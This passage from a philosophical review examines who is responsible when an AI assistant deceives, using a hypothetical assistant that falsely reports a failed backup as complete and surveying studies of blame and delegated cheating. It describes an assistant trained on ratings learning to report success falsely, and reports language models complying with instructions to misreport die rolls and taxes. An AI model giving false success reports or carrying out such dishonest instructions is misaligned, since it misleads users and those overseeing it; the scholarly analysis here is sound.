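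The comparison works well for deciding which practices to examine and stop, but less well for deciding whom to blame. An employer who discovers that a sensible-looking test excludes more women than men can have a duty to replace it without having been blameworthy for adopting it. Simon wants to lower the barrier to attributing responsibility, but a broader definition of deception can't by itself make a developer blameworthy. She also appeals to negligence and to the idea that those with more power bear more responsibility, but both would support blaming a careless developer however deception is defined.

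Focusing on the deceived person can also shift responsibility onto her. Coeckelbergh quotes Robert and Linda Sparrow's claim that failing to see the world accurately is "itself a (minor) moral failure". Coeckelbergh himself compares interactive technology to stage magic and describes the illusion as a performance that designers and users create together, so they share responsibility for it. That plausibly describes someone who enjoys pretending that a robot is her pet, but not the bookkeeper, who wasn't pretending. Google made a cruder version of this argument in a court case over its AI summaries. According to the Prindle Institute (2026), the company said users should know not to trust such information blindly, but the court wasn't persuaded.

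### Three kinds of robotic deception

Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, offers a definition in which the deceiver's purpose still matters. A robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to that signal, and this serves some ulterior end belonging to the robot or to a third party. He distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the signal is about:

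- External state deception concerns the world outside the robot. A medical robot might exaggerate someone's illness to sell her unnecessary treatment.
- Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks. A companion robot might express affection without feeling any.
- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or state that the robot has. A robot might turn its eyes away while a hidden camera goes on recording.

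A false report about a backup belongs to the first kind, which Danaher considers the least interesting philosophically. He thinks the rules for people should apply to robots too, so it is wrong for a robot to deceive someone about such a thing if it would be wrong for a human.

This overlooks the main difficulty, although it sounds like common sense. Whether a human did wrong often depends on why he said what he said. The human assistant who wanted to go home early did wrong, whereas one who honestly misread the log would at most have been careless. Danaher's definition distinguishes these cases because only the first involves an ulterior end. But if both companies were careful, it is unclear whether the AI's false report served anybody's end. If training rewarded reports of success, one might say that earning approval was the AI's own end. Danaher allows that a sophisticated robot could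 have its own goals, and acknowledges that it may be hard to say who is responsible for an external state deception.

Danaher is less worried than most critics about robots that seem to care. His "ethical behaviourism" is a view about evidence. People can't inspect each other's feelings directly, so they judge those feelings by behaviour, and Danaher thinks they should judge robots the same way. In his view, a robot that consistently acts like a friend isn't deceiving anyone just because it is a robot, though it may be deceptive if its other behaviour is inconsistent with friendship.

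Hidden state deception worries Danaher more, because it can amount to betrayal. He draws on Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as a sale, and thick ones, such as friendship, which involve a shared history and duties of loyalty. He thinks a companion robot that secretly spies on its owner does something worse than an ordinary device that collects the same data, because the robot undermines a relationship that its own behaviour led her to form. He notes the odd consequence that people can accuse a robot of betrayal only if they accept that their relationship with it was real.

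The bookkeeper has a thin relationship with her accounting software, much like a customer's with the robot barista in Danaher's example. But Danaher also mentions lawyers and trustees, whose clients can demand loyalty without being their friends. He suggests that if robots took on similar roles, they or whoever controls them might have similar duties. An assistant that managed the bookkeeper's accounts would be closer to such a role than one that copies files. But even a trustee can take care and still make a mistake, without being disloyal.

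### Stricter standards for machines

Tarsney disagrees with Danaher about external facts and thinks that AI systems should be held to stricter standards than people. One of his reasons is practical. The usual standards refer to intentions, which are often missing or impossible to establish. If a political campaign has a language model write individual messages to voters, some may mislead them without anyone on the staff knowing.

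Tarsney's other reason is that people can safely tolerate a good deal of mild deception from each other. For example, a lawyer may say she is confident the jury will acquit her client, or a car maker may mention its safety award but not the better one a competitor won. Listeners expect this and allow for it. People are also roughly equal in their powers of persuasion, which limits how much anyone can gain from mild deception. But an AI system might write personal messages to millions of people, or learn to mislead them very effectively without saying anything false. People may also come to trust it too much to check what it says. Tarsney says he relies on navigation apps so blindly that one could easily route him past particular billboards.

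The bookkeeper knows how to discount a colleague's "it should be fine". She has had less practice with AI assistants, and this one sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong. Tarsney also cites Owain Evans and colleagues, who argue that machines may be able to meet higher standards than people consistently, that a machine's freedom to lie matters less than a person's, and that checking machines could be much cheaper than checking people.

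Two of Tarsney's remedies apply easily to the backup case. He proposes "defensive systems" that add relevant context to what an AI writes, and a simple one could print the last lines of the log next to the assistant's report. He also wants AI-generated text to carry a record of the model, the prompt and the original output. With that record, the bookkeeper could check whether the deployer had told the assistant to sound reassuring.

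Tarsney and Danaher disagree less than they seem to, because Tarsney's standard applies to output and doesn't settle whether anyone did wrong. A dairy that sells a contaminated bottle of milk has breached a hygiene standard even if everyone there was careful. Regulators could likewise treat the assistant's false report as a breach without deciding whether anyone had wronged the bookkeeper. Tarsney's standard would protect her better than one that required proof of intention, but it leaves open whether she should feel wronged.

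### The hidden human

Some sceptics object to any talk of deceptive machines. They argue that a computer has no intention to deceive and no inner sense of what is true or false, so anyone it misleads should look for a hidden human who benefits. Danaher doesn't go that far, but he suggests asking whose motives a robot's signals really serve. He names this question after Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano writes love letters for the handsome Christian to send to Roxane, and she falls in love with their writer without knowing who he is.

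This advice is useful to anyone whose companion chatbot acts sad when she tries to cancel her subscription, because it can expose a human deceiver. The bookkeeper's false report is harder to explain this way. The deployer had a contented customer while she believed the report, but probably lost her when she found out it was false. The florist is more profitable because she never found out and still pays. A company might therefore benefit from false reports overall, even if it loses some customers who discover them.

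Someone can benefit from a falsehood without deceiving anyone, as an umbrella seller does when a forecast of rain is mistaken. To find a hidden deceiver, an investigator would have to show that someone wanted the false reports, or knew about them and let them continue because they were profitable. A search for beneficiaries may turn up that evidence, but the sceptics are wrong if they assume that it must exist.

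### When the wrong goes with the deceiver

A death in a car crash is plainly bad, whoever is to blame for it. People can ask whether anyone was at fault without doubting that something terrible happened. Deception may be different. If part of what makes it wrong is the deceiver's attitude, then taking away the deceiver may take away that part of the wrong as well:

1. What makes deceiving someone wrong, beyond the harm it causes, is that the deceiver uses her, betrays her or is insincere with her.
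2. The assistant can't do any of these things in the morally relevant sense.
3. If both companies were careful, nobody there did any of them to the bookkeeper either.
4. So nothing happened to her that was wrong in the way that deceiving someone is wrong.

The first premise comes from the literature on human lying, and the second from philosophers such as Véliz, who deny that algorithms are moral agents. The argument combining them is a reconstruction, though Löhr raises a related worry about statements that commit nobody. Matthias describes damage for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. The conclusion here is instead that it is uncertain whether there was any wrong to be responsible for, apart from the damage.

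A defender of the comparison with crashes could point out that murder also depends on the killer's attitude. If nobody meant to kill the victim, he wasn't murdered, but his death is still a great loss. In the florist's case, if nobody lied to her, all that remains is a false belief that never caused her any loss.

There are at least four ways to respond to the argument. One is to accept its conclusion and say that only harm remains. The others are to look for the wrong in the machine, in the designers, or in what happened to the bookkeeper, even if nobody wronged her.

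### Only harm

The simplest response is to accept the conclusion. On this view, the bookkeeper lost her files, and perhaps someone should compensate her, but she has nothing further to resent. People who say, as Sharkey and Sharkey do, that deception by robots is wrong only when it does harm are close to this position.

How many people have a complaint then depends on what counts as harm. In the earlier example, an assistant gives 10,000 false reports a day, and one in a hundred leads someone to delete their only copy of something. If harm means lost files, only those 100 people a day have a complaint. If Fehige and Wessels are right, all 10,000 are worse off, provided that they want not to have false beliefs about their files, which would give the companies a reason to care about the florist.

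That reason is very weak, however, and would be just as strong if a faulty progress bar had misled her. Many people feel that something worse has happened when an assistant plainly tells them something false. Their feeling may only be a habit carried over from dealing with people, as when someone swears at a car that won't start. Anyone who accepts that only harm remains when a machine deceives has to call this resentment an understandable mistake.

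### The machine as wrongdoer

Another response is to argue that the assistant can have the relevant attitudes. If training rewarded reports of success because graders believed them, the assistant meets Dung's minimum standard for deception, and it arguably used the bookkeeper's belief to achieve a goal of its own. That resembles what Kant condemns, though Dung doesn't draw this conclusion.

But the orchids that imitate female wasps also use beliefs, or something like beliefs, and nobody thinks they disrespect the wasps. For Kant, using someone merely as a means is a failure to give her the respect she is owed, and only something that can owe respect can fail in this way. The machine could be a wrongdoer only if it could have duties to the bookkeeper, and having a goal isn't enough for that.

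Semler's distinction between agents that can act wrongly and agents that can be responsible allows for a future machine that does wrong without being to blame. Danaher's ethical behaviourism would let people infer a deceitful intention from consistent behaviour, but he defends it partly on grounds of caution. If a robot might have feelings, it is safer to treat it as though it does. Behaviour that would justify being kind to a machine may still not justify accusing it of deceit, because doubt about whether something is a culprit is normally a reason not to condemn it.

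### The designers' carelessness

The people who built or sold the assistant might instead be the ones who did wrong. In her account of negligent deception, Shiffrin argues that people who invite others to rely on their statements have a duty to take care over what those others come to believe, and that neglecting this duty wrongs the person misled. She was writing about human speakers, but her account extends easily to a deployer that never tested its assistant on failed backups.

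This gives the bookkeeper a better complaint than one about a defective product, because the deployer owed it to her to be careful about what she was led to believe, and it failed her. The florist has the same complaint, even though she lost nothing. In that respect, carelessness about what people believe is more like lying than like careless driving. A company whose false report does no damage has still misled its customer, whereas a driver who narrowly misses someone hasn't injured him.

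The complaint is still about carelessness, though, and most people would mind a lie more. A company is harder to classify if it knows about the false reports and keeps them because customers like good news. It doesn't need any particular customer to believe anything false, but it profits from a practice that works only while customers don't know about it, which is how Korsgaard describes using people. It comes very close to deceiving its customers, and closer still if it hides what it knows.

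If both companies took proper care, none of this applies, and Shiffrin would say that the assistant did not deceive the bookkeeper. Anyone who doubts that needs to explain how a person can be wronged when nobody acted badly.

### Wronged, though no one did wrong

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem about killing. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson considers a man falling from a cliff towards someone below. He didn't jump and can't change course, but Thomson says he will violate the other person's right not to be killed if he lands on him. She thinks this explains why the person below may defend himself. On her view, someone can violate a right without being at fault, or even doing anything. Jeff McMahan objects that only something subject to moral constraints can violate a right, so a falling boulder or a charging tiger that kills someone doesn't violate that person's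 rights.

The same dispute arises over self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. A car has no duties, so if violating a right means breaching a duty, the car can't violate a pedestrian's rights by running her over. One answer is that she just had bad luck, as if lightning had struck her. Many people find that too weak, because someone chose to put the car on the road. Thomson's view would let them say that her rights were violated, but McMahan's objection applies. A third proposal is to build machines that act as though they had duties. That would protect pedestrians, but the machines still wouldn't have any duties to them.

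The difficulty is greater for deception than for killing. A right not to be killed protects a person's life, and it is fairly easy to imagine a boulder or a car threatening a life. If a right not to be deceived protects people from being used or betrayed, a machine that can't use or betray anyone doesn't threaten what the right protects. For Thomson's view to help the bookkeeper, the right would have to protect something else, such as her ability to decide using true information. But nobody has a general right to true information. If she had misread the log herself, she would have been just as misinformed, and no one would have violated her rights.

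A more modest proposal is that she had a right against the deployer in particular. The deployer had undertaken to tell her how the copying had gone, so it owed her one of Jonker's directed duties. If it undertook to report correctly, not just to try hard, it breached that duty by giving her a false report, however careful it had been. This extends Jonker's account to a case he doesn't discuss. The railway with the faulty departure board is in the same position as the deployer.

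On this proposal, the deployer breached a duty to the bookkeeper, although nobody is to blame. The deployer wronged her, but not in the way a liar does. Her case differs from Thomson's case of the falling man, where nobody wrongs the person he threatens if McMahan is right that such a man can't violate a right. The florist has the same claim as the bookkeeper, since she didn't get a true report either.

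The proposal depends on what the deployer promised. A company could promise only to take reasonable care, and it would keep that promise by being careful. It would have to make that limit plain to customers, because someone who reads "the backup is complete" will naturally think the company means to tell her whether it is.

Some of what people object to in a lie would still be missing, but it isn't clear that anyone should regret this. Suppose human assistants gave false reports on three tasks in every thousand, some of them lies, and the AI assistant did so on only one. Someone who insisted on human assistants so that there would be a liar to resent would accept three times as many false reports. The bookkeeper has good reason to prefer the machine, and to expect the deployer to admit that it owed her a true report and didn't give her one.

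## Whom people blame when a machine deceives

Researchers have studied whom people blame for an AI assistant's falsehood mainly by giving online volunteers a short story and asking them who did wrong. The volunteers' answers depend a good deal on what they read about the machine's mind, and on whether they are asked about anyone else who might be at fault.

### Did the robot lie?

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, gave 333 people in the United States a story about a London hotel. A guest asks Ken, the receptionist, if she can see the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he says that the manager isn't in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. They then said whether he had lied and rated, from 1 to 7, how much blame he deserved.

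Of those who read about the human, 92% said he had lied, and 92% of those who read about the robot said it had. The blame ratings didn't differ significantly either. In another version, the manager had gone out without Ken's knowledge, so Ken's statement was accidentally true. In that version, 75% said that the human had lied and 64% said that the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance.

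So people are willing to say that a robot lied. But the participants learned from the story what Ken thinks, which is what philosophers dispute about real systems. The bookkeeper has no narrator to tell her what her assistant thought about the backup. Kneer also asked only about Ken, so participants who blamed the robot's makers had no direct way to say so. The study appeared before ChatGPT, so its participants had to imagine a machine quite unlike anything they had used.

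People might also be speaking loosely when they say a robot lies or knows things, as they do when they say a car doesn't want to start. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested this with a story that involves no deception. Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields, uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. The 513 participants read that Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot, and that he did or didn't know about the pollution. They rated several descriptions of Jarvis's state of mind, including that he "knew" (with and without quotation marks) and that he merely "had information". If they had been speaking loosely, they should have preferred the cautious descriptions for the robot, but they didn't.

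### Less blame after more harm

Stuart and Kneer also varied the weather. In a dry season the pollution made many people seriously ill, and in a wet one the rain diluted it and nobody suffered.

Blame depended most on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. Participants blamed the company about as much as the human employee. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than either, whether or not it had known. They also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, although people usually blame one another more when someone is harmed. This difference is uncertain, because it was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it didn't.

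Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible, so that the blame doesn't disappear. If nobody is hurt, people have less need of a human culprit and can blame the robot freely. If Stuart and Kneer are right, people do sense a responsibility gap, or the threat of one, and try to close it. But they didn't ask participants whom else they blamed, so the study can't confirm that participants were looking for a human culprit.

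If the same pattern held for deception, people would blame the backup assistant less for misleading the bookkeeper, who lost her files, than for misleading the florist, who lost nothing. That would be odd, because the assistant gave both of them the same report. But it would fit Kneer's hotel study, where the lie did little harm and people blamed the robot as much as the human.

### Designers, companies and users

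Other researchers have let participants choose whom to blame. Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023), in *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, asked 424 people in the United States about deception by either a human or an AI working as a secretary, marketing expert, lawyer, drug company spokesperson or government spokesperson. In one story, a marketing AI never says anything false but designs a misleading offer to exploit most people's mistaken belief that a quarter is more than a third.

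Participants found the deception about equally permissible whether a human or an AI did it. They also rated each party's responsibility from 0 to 10, and gave whoever benefited from the deception a score about half a point lower when an AI did the deceiving (0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.91). A company that profits from deception might therefore escape a little blame by having a machine do it. However, the AI version of the question also listed the machine's developers, so participants may have rated the beneficiary lower because they had one more party to hold responsible.

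Sarkadi and colleagues claim in their discussion that participants also held the AI deceiver less responsible than the human one, but their regression found no significant difference. They put more emphasis on the finding that religious participants held the developers more responsible. However, those participants also gave higher ratings to the deceiver and the beneficiary, trusted the agents more and found the deception more permissible, so they may just have used the upper end of the scale more.

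These stories are about imaginary machines that deceive on purpose. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), Zhan, Xu and colleagues instead surveyed 220 British and American users of ChatGPT, all of whom said they had received deceptive answers from it. "Banal deception" is the media scholar Simone Natale's term for cases where people form false beliefs because of how a technology presents things, though the technology has no motive. Asked who was responsible for misleading answers, 50% chose ChatGPT's designers or creators, 21% chose ChatGPT itself and 10% chose users.

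The survey counted many things as deception. The most common complaint, from 54% of participants, was that answers were too simple, while only 16% reported made-up stories. Many participants were therefore holding designers responsible for something much milder than a false report about a backup.

Zhan and colleagues also interviewed twelve of these users in January and February 2024. Some complained that ChatGPT knew nothing about recent events, or nothing after 2021, so they had much weaker systems in mind than the agents of 2026. Nine of the twelve said that ChatGPT wasn't conscious, didn't mean to deceive anyone and shouldn't be held responsible. An engineer at a robotics company said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence." Only a civil servant held ChatGPT itself responsible, because he had been dealing with ChatGPT.

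At least eight of the nine who excused ChatGPT named its developers, the company that runs it or its users as responsible, but they disagreed about which. A clinical researcher thought that the company was responsible because it decides what ChatGPT says, and that the developers have no control over that. A chef said she expected the company to answer for its content, as she would expect eBay or Amazon to, but she also blamed her own ignorance for her poor results. The twelve were more like the florist than the bookkeeper, because none had suffered serious consequences.

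The kind of deception seems to matter too. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) tested Danaher's three kinds on 498 people, each of whom read one story. Participants disapproved most of the robot that concealed a capacity it had, and they often said that someone other than the robot was involved in the deception. They generally approved of the robot that misrepresented the outside world, the kind of deception in the backup case. But this approval probably wouldn't extend to the bookkeeper's assistant, because people will forgive a lie told to spare someone's feelings, and a false report about a backup isn't told for that reason.

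Nearly all participants could name someone responsible, but this does not show that ordinary people see no responsibility gap, because Zhan and colleagues asked about responsibility, a word with at least four senses. A user who says that the designers are responsible may mean that they deserve resentment, or only that they should explain the problem and fix it. Users also had to guess how careful OpenAI had been, and a responsibility gap arises only if the people involved took proper care. Researchers could test this better by telling participants that both companies had taken every reasonable precaution, asking specifically about blame, and letting them answer "nobody".

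### Being blamed and deserving it

Surveys can show whom people blame, but not whether that blame is justified. Even if nine in ten people blamed a driver whose newly serviced brakes failed, they would be mistaken, because she has an excuse.

Stuart and Kneer accept that their data don't settle whether machines are proper objects of blame. But they argue that if blaming machines becomes widespread enough, it will eventually gain moral and legal significance, and that public opinion often decides who is blameworthy. Legislators do respond to public anger. But public opinion has also condemned many innocent people, and we can call them innocent only if being blamed is different from being blameworthy.

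The participants who blamed Ken the robot as much as Ken the human disagree less than they seem to with most of the philosophers who have written on the subject. Sparrow, Véliz, List, Semler and Keshet differ about what machines could become, but all deny that existing systems are responsible for what they do. Ken has thoughts and makes his own decisions by stipulation, and List or Semler could accept that a machine with enough of the right abilities would deserve blame. When Zhan and colleagues asked users about a real chatbot and offered other culprits, only about a fifth chose the machine.

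That fifth of users does disagree with the philosophers, unless they meant only that ChatGPT had caused the false belief. They might have had a good reason that philosophers have missed, or they might have reacted to fluent first-person sentences as they would to a human speaker. A survey could help decide between these explanations by asking people for their reasons, then telling them how the system works and checking whether they change their minds. If most did, their original answers would be weak evidence that machines deserve blame.

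### Deceiving without asking for it

The studies so far asked people to judge a deception that had already happened. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied how people behave when a machine can be dishonest for them. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned a cent for each point they reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. In the first study, 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three ways to instruct a simple program to do it.

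| How the reports were made | What participants had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Report each roll | About 95% |
| By a program following rules | Specify what to report for each number on the die | About 75% |
| By a program trained on examples | Choose a set of example reports that was honest, partly inflated or all sixes | About 50% |
| By a program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

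In a second study, 596 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were nearly the same. The dial had seven settings, and anyone who moved it one notch away from accuracy counted as cheating, which makes dishonesty look somewhat more common than it was. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported rolls.

Köbis and colleagues explain the differences by how much cheating damages people's view of themselves as honest. Someone who types "6" after rolling a 2 has to see herself as a liar. Someone who turns a dial towards profit gets the same false report without stating it, and can tell herself that the machine worked out the details. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The researchers hadn't expected honesty to fall from 95% to 75% when people wrote rules, and vagueness can't be the reason, because a person writing a rule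 has to spell out the false report. They also found no clear pattern in how guilty and how responsible participants said they felt.

A company could get an AI assistant to deceive customers in much the same way. Suppose the deployer's product manager wants higher customer ratings and tells the designer to train the assistant to maximise them. Customers give higher ratings when told that a task has succeeded, so the assistant learns to report success even when the task failed. The manager never asks for a false report and may never read one. If a customer complains, the manager can truthfully say that nobody told the assistant to mislead her.

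The strength of this excuse depends on what else the manager could have been asking for. In the die-rolling task, no honest report could earn more than 35 cents, so anyone who turned the dial towards profit was effectively asking for false reports. But a manager who asks for high ratings may only want the assistant to please customers honestly, such as by making backups fail less often. His excuse gets weaker once he has reason to think that the assistant is raising its ratings dishonestly. If he then avoids looking at the reports so that he can go on denying it, he is much closer to someone who orders a deception than to someone who fails to foresee one.

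In a third study, Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write instructions in ordinary language for a human and for a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and participants asked for no more of it from the chatbot than from the human. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents did so about 40% of the time, even though they lost money by refusing. Of the four language models tested, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time.

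In a fourth study, people earned money and then had to declare it for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. When told to declare nothing, 26% of the human agents and 61% of the machine agents obeyed. An equal share of each group, 35%, refused and declared everything. The remaining humans mostly compromised by declaring part of the income, which the machines rarely did.

A manager who tells human staff to mislead customers therefore risks that some will refuse or water down the instruction. The risk may be lower with a machine, depending on the model and the task. These four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. Newer models may not be harder to misuse. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the easiest to correct in the die-rolling task. Even a general reminder about fairness and integrity made it report honestly most of the time. The other three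 still mostly cheated unless the researchers ended the user's instructions with an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls.

A ban that specific works only if someone has anticipated the particular falsehood. A company that sells a backup assistant can reasonably be expected to foresee false reports about backups. Köbis and colleagues also recommend against interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. They add that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to humans. A product manager can hint to an employee over lunch at what he wants, but he has to give an assistant its goal in a form the company can keep. If the deployer kept those instructions and its test results, the bookkeeper could find out whether the deployer had merely failed to prevent false reports or had set a goal that it knew would produce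 them.

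## Accepting responsibility without being at fault

Suppose the deployer did keep its records, and they show both companies took every reasonable precaution. The bookkeeper then has nobody to blame for the false report. Several philosophers think someone should take responsibility anyway, much as a host might pay to clean a guest's coat after another guest spills wine on it. They disagree about who should do so and whether refusing would be wrong.

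### Volunteering for blame

In a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons, Champagne and Tonkens argue that a senior commander can accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever the weapons do, and that the commander's job should require this. They call it "blank check" responsibility.

Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, replies with a dilemma. If the commander was at fault for a killing, she deserves blame whatever she agreed to beforehand. If she wasn't at fault, her agreement can't make her blameworthy, just as people don't become worthy of hatred by declaring that they are. Similarly, a chief executive might announce that he alone is to blame for his company's false reports. He can resign or give up his bonus, but if he wasn't at fault, he can't make it fitting for the bookkeeper to resent him.

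Kiener thinks people can instead volunteer to answer for what happened. Whoever does so owes the victim an explanation, and may also owe her an apology, later check-ins on how she is doing, and steps to prevent a repetition. He compares this to promising to help a friend move house, which creates a duty that the person may not have had before. Similarly, the deployer could become answerable for a false report by telling the bookkeeper that it takes responsibility, even after the harm is done.

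To explain how words alone could do this, Kiener draws on the philosopher David Owens, who argues that promises bind because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them. Someone who has received a promise can insist that it be kept or release the person who made it. Kiener thinks people who have suffered harm have a similar interest. The bookkeeper wants an explanation, but she also wants to be owed one, so that her loss is more than an entry in an insurer's files. She also wants to decide when the company has done enough. But wanting someone to have a duty doesn't give anyone that duty, so if nobody is at fault, someone has to take it on voluntarily.

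Kiener limits who can accept responsibility to people involved in developing or using the system, since a stranger's apology would explain nothing and might be insulting. Among those involved, he values the acceptance more when it comes from someone who was close to the outcome or contributed a lot to it. Closeness is a poor guide in the backup case, because the person closest to the outcome was the bookkeeper herself. The deployer is the next closest, and it also wrote the check that failed to catch the error.

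Kiener thinks taking responsibility is usually generous but optional. It can become a duty when the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully take responsibility, because refusing would humiliate the victim. He quotes Adam Smith's remark that people regard making no apology as "the highest brutality". Kiener would also allow certain jobs to require it in advance, since having to explain oneself is a much lighter burden than punishment. This kind of answerability without fault is the central idea of his book *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (Kiener, 2025). If the deployer accepted such a duty when it began selling the assistant, the florist would have a claim to an explanation too, even though she lost nothing.

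### Parents, pets and programmers

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) argues that people who build AI systems have less choice about whether to accept responsibility. Goetze starts from cases in which people already answer for what others do. At a family dinner, a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. People expect the parents to apologise, make sure the cousin is unharmed and help to clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves. Dog owners whose dogs bite and employees whose company pollutes a river are in a similar position.

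Goetze says that these people are "morally entangled" with the child, the dog or the company, because it is unclear where their agency ends and the other's begins. Computing professionals are entangled with their systems because they chose the training data, set the rewards and decided when training was finished. They are also often in the best position to foresee harm and correct it. They should therefore take on much of what a guilty person would owe, including an apology, an explanation, compensation where possible, and changes to the system and to the way they build such systems.

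Refusing to take responsibility can be a further wrong. Goetze thinks the duty is stronger when the connection is more central to who someone is, which is why it seems worse for a parent to refuse than for a citizen whose state has done wrong. This is hard to accept when applied to professionals. An engineer who works only for the salary would owe the bookkeeper less than a devoted colleague who did the same work. Goetze could reply that what counts is the engineer's role, however she feels about it. But then the duty seems to depend on what she did and what she can now put right, and her identity no longer explains much.

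### Sharing the work

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, describe a radiologist who suspects a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. Nobody can explain why the system got it wrong. Lang and colleagues think it would be unfair to make one person bear all the responsibility, so they divide it between those who use the system and those who build it.

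They leave open whether their scheme suits fields outside medicine, but think it may work where organisations have clear structures. The last column extends the scheme to the backup case.

| What someone has to take on | In medicine | In the backup case |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipating the system's errors | Developers | The designer tests the assistant on many kinds of backup log |
| Explaining its conclusions | Clinicians and hospitals | The deployer tells the bookkeeper why it didn't catch the false report |
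| Accounting for past harm | Clinicians and hospitals | The deployer apologises and helps her to recover her files |
| Preventing a repetition | Developers | The designer uses the misreported log to improve the assistant |

Both groups have reason to take on these tasks because they chose to rely on a system they couldn't fully understand, knowing that it would sometimes be wrong. Lang and colleagues also worry that refusing would damage people's characters. Clinicians might start rubber-stamping the system's recommendations, and developers might become callous towards the people their products affect.

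The duty to explain raises a problem, because nobody can explain an opaque system's conclusion, and Lang and colleagues accept that people can't have a duty to do the impossible. But the radiologist can explain why he relied on the system, which may be much of what the patient's family wants to know. The deployer can explain more. It may never learn exactly why the model wrote "complete", but it can tell the bookkeeper that an overnight update changed how the backup program records errors and that the deployer's own check missed the change.

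Lang and colleagues describe the choice of whether to take responsibility as "forced supererogation", the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's term for a choice between an especially admirable act and one that is wrong but not blameworthy. On their view, taking responsibility is admirable and refusing is wrong, but nobody can be blamed for refusing because nobody was to blame for the original error. But refusing is a separate act. A hospital that refuses to talk to the family knows what it is doing, whereas the radiologist couldn't have known that the system was mistaken. If refusing is wrong and the hospital has no excuse, it is hard to see why the hospital isn't to blame for it. A deployer that took every care with its assistant could therefore still deserve the bookkeeper's resentment for how it treats her complaint.

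### An apology for a lie nobody told

Most examples in these papers involve physical harm. The radiologist's case comes closest to deception, and Lang and colleagues imagine him telling the patient, "I imparted a false sense of security." He can say this because he gave the advice himself, whereas nobody at the deployer told the bookkeeper anything.

Kiener holds that a genuine apology requires the speaker to be responsible for what happened. Otherwise it is only an expression of regret, which anyone could offer. If the assistant was speaking on the deployer's behalf, the deployer is already answerable for the report and doesn't need to volunteer to take responsibility. Volunteering would matter more for a general-purpose chatbot, which says many things no company assigned it to say. A company that accepted responsibility in advance for whatever its chatbot tells people would give every misled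 user someone to complain to.

An apology also has to describe what the speaker is apologising for. The careful deployer can't truthfully apologise for lying, and saying "we lied to you" would give the bookkeeper another false belief. But it can apologise for telling her that her files were safe when they weren't. That answers much of her complaint, because it acknowledges that she was entitled to rely on the report and that the mistake wasn't hers.

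A liar's apology has to do more than the apology of a company that deployed an AI carefully. If a human assistant lied to a bookkeeper so that he could go home early, he would have to admit that he put his evening ahead of her files and show that he no longer thinks this was acceptable. The careful company has no such attitude to renounce, so if the bookkeeper still wants a confession, she wants the company to confess to something that didn't happen.

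A careless company might gladly apologise, because "We take full responsibility" sounds generous and can leave the impression that nobody was at fault. In *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era?*, Kiener points out that whether a person deserves blame depends on the quality of their answer, which may or may not contain a good excuse. The deployer therefore has to tell the bookkeeper enough for her to judge its excuse, including what its tests found. If testers had warned about false reports and the company deliberately concealed this in its apology, the company would itself be deceiving her, and there would be people to blame for that deception.

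Unlike most crash victims, people who are deceived may not know that anything has happened to them. The florist doesn't know that her report was false, so she will never ask for an explanation. In the earlier example, 9,900 of the 10,000 false reports a day don't cause the kind of damage the bookkeeper suffered, and if the company only answers complaints, most of the people who received them may never learn the truth. Anyone who takes responsibility for a false statement should therefore try to correct it, even if nobody has complained. The deployer might have to search its records for other failed backups and write to the customers affected. A correction would help the florist more than an apology, because she may one day delete her second copy.

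### Gaps worth having

Some philosophers, including Danaher in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), think responsibility gaps can be a good thing. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring explain in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (2023) that he has in mind moral dilemmas in which every choice sacrifices an obligation or value. People who make such choices may go on doubting whether they did the right thing, and letting a machine decide can spare them some of that burden.

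Some dilemmas of this kind are about honesty. For example, a care worker may have to decide whether to tell a woman with dementia, for the fifth time that day, that her husband is dead. A robot that answered her would relieve him of the decision. But Köbis and colleagues suggested about their die-rolling experiments that people who cheat through a machine may also feel relieved at not having to tell the lie themselves. Danaher's argument doesn't apply to the false backup report, which involved no dilemma because nothing weighed against telling the bookkeeper the truth.

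Munch and colleagues offer a broader argument. They imagine a government choosing whether human officials or an AI system should decide who receives financial aid. Both make the same number of errors. When an official wrongs an applicant, the applicant suffers, but having done wrong is also bad for the official, even if nobody finds out. Using the AI system avoids this second harm, which gives the government some reason to prefer it.

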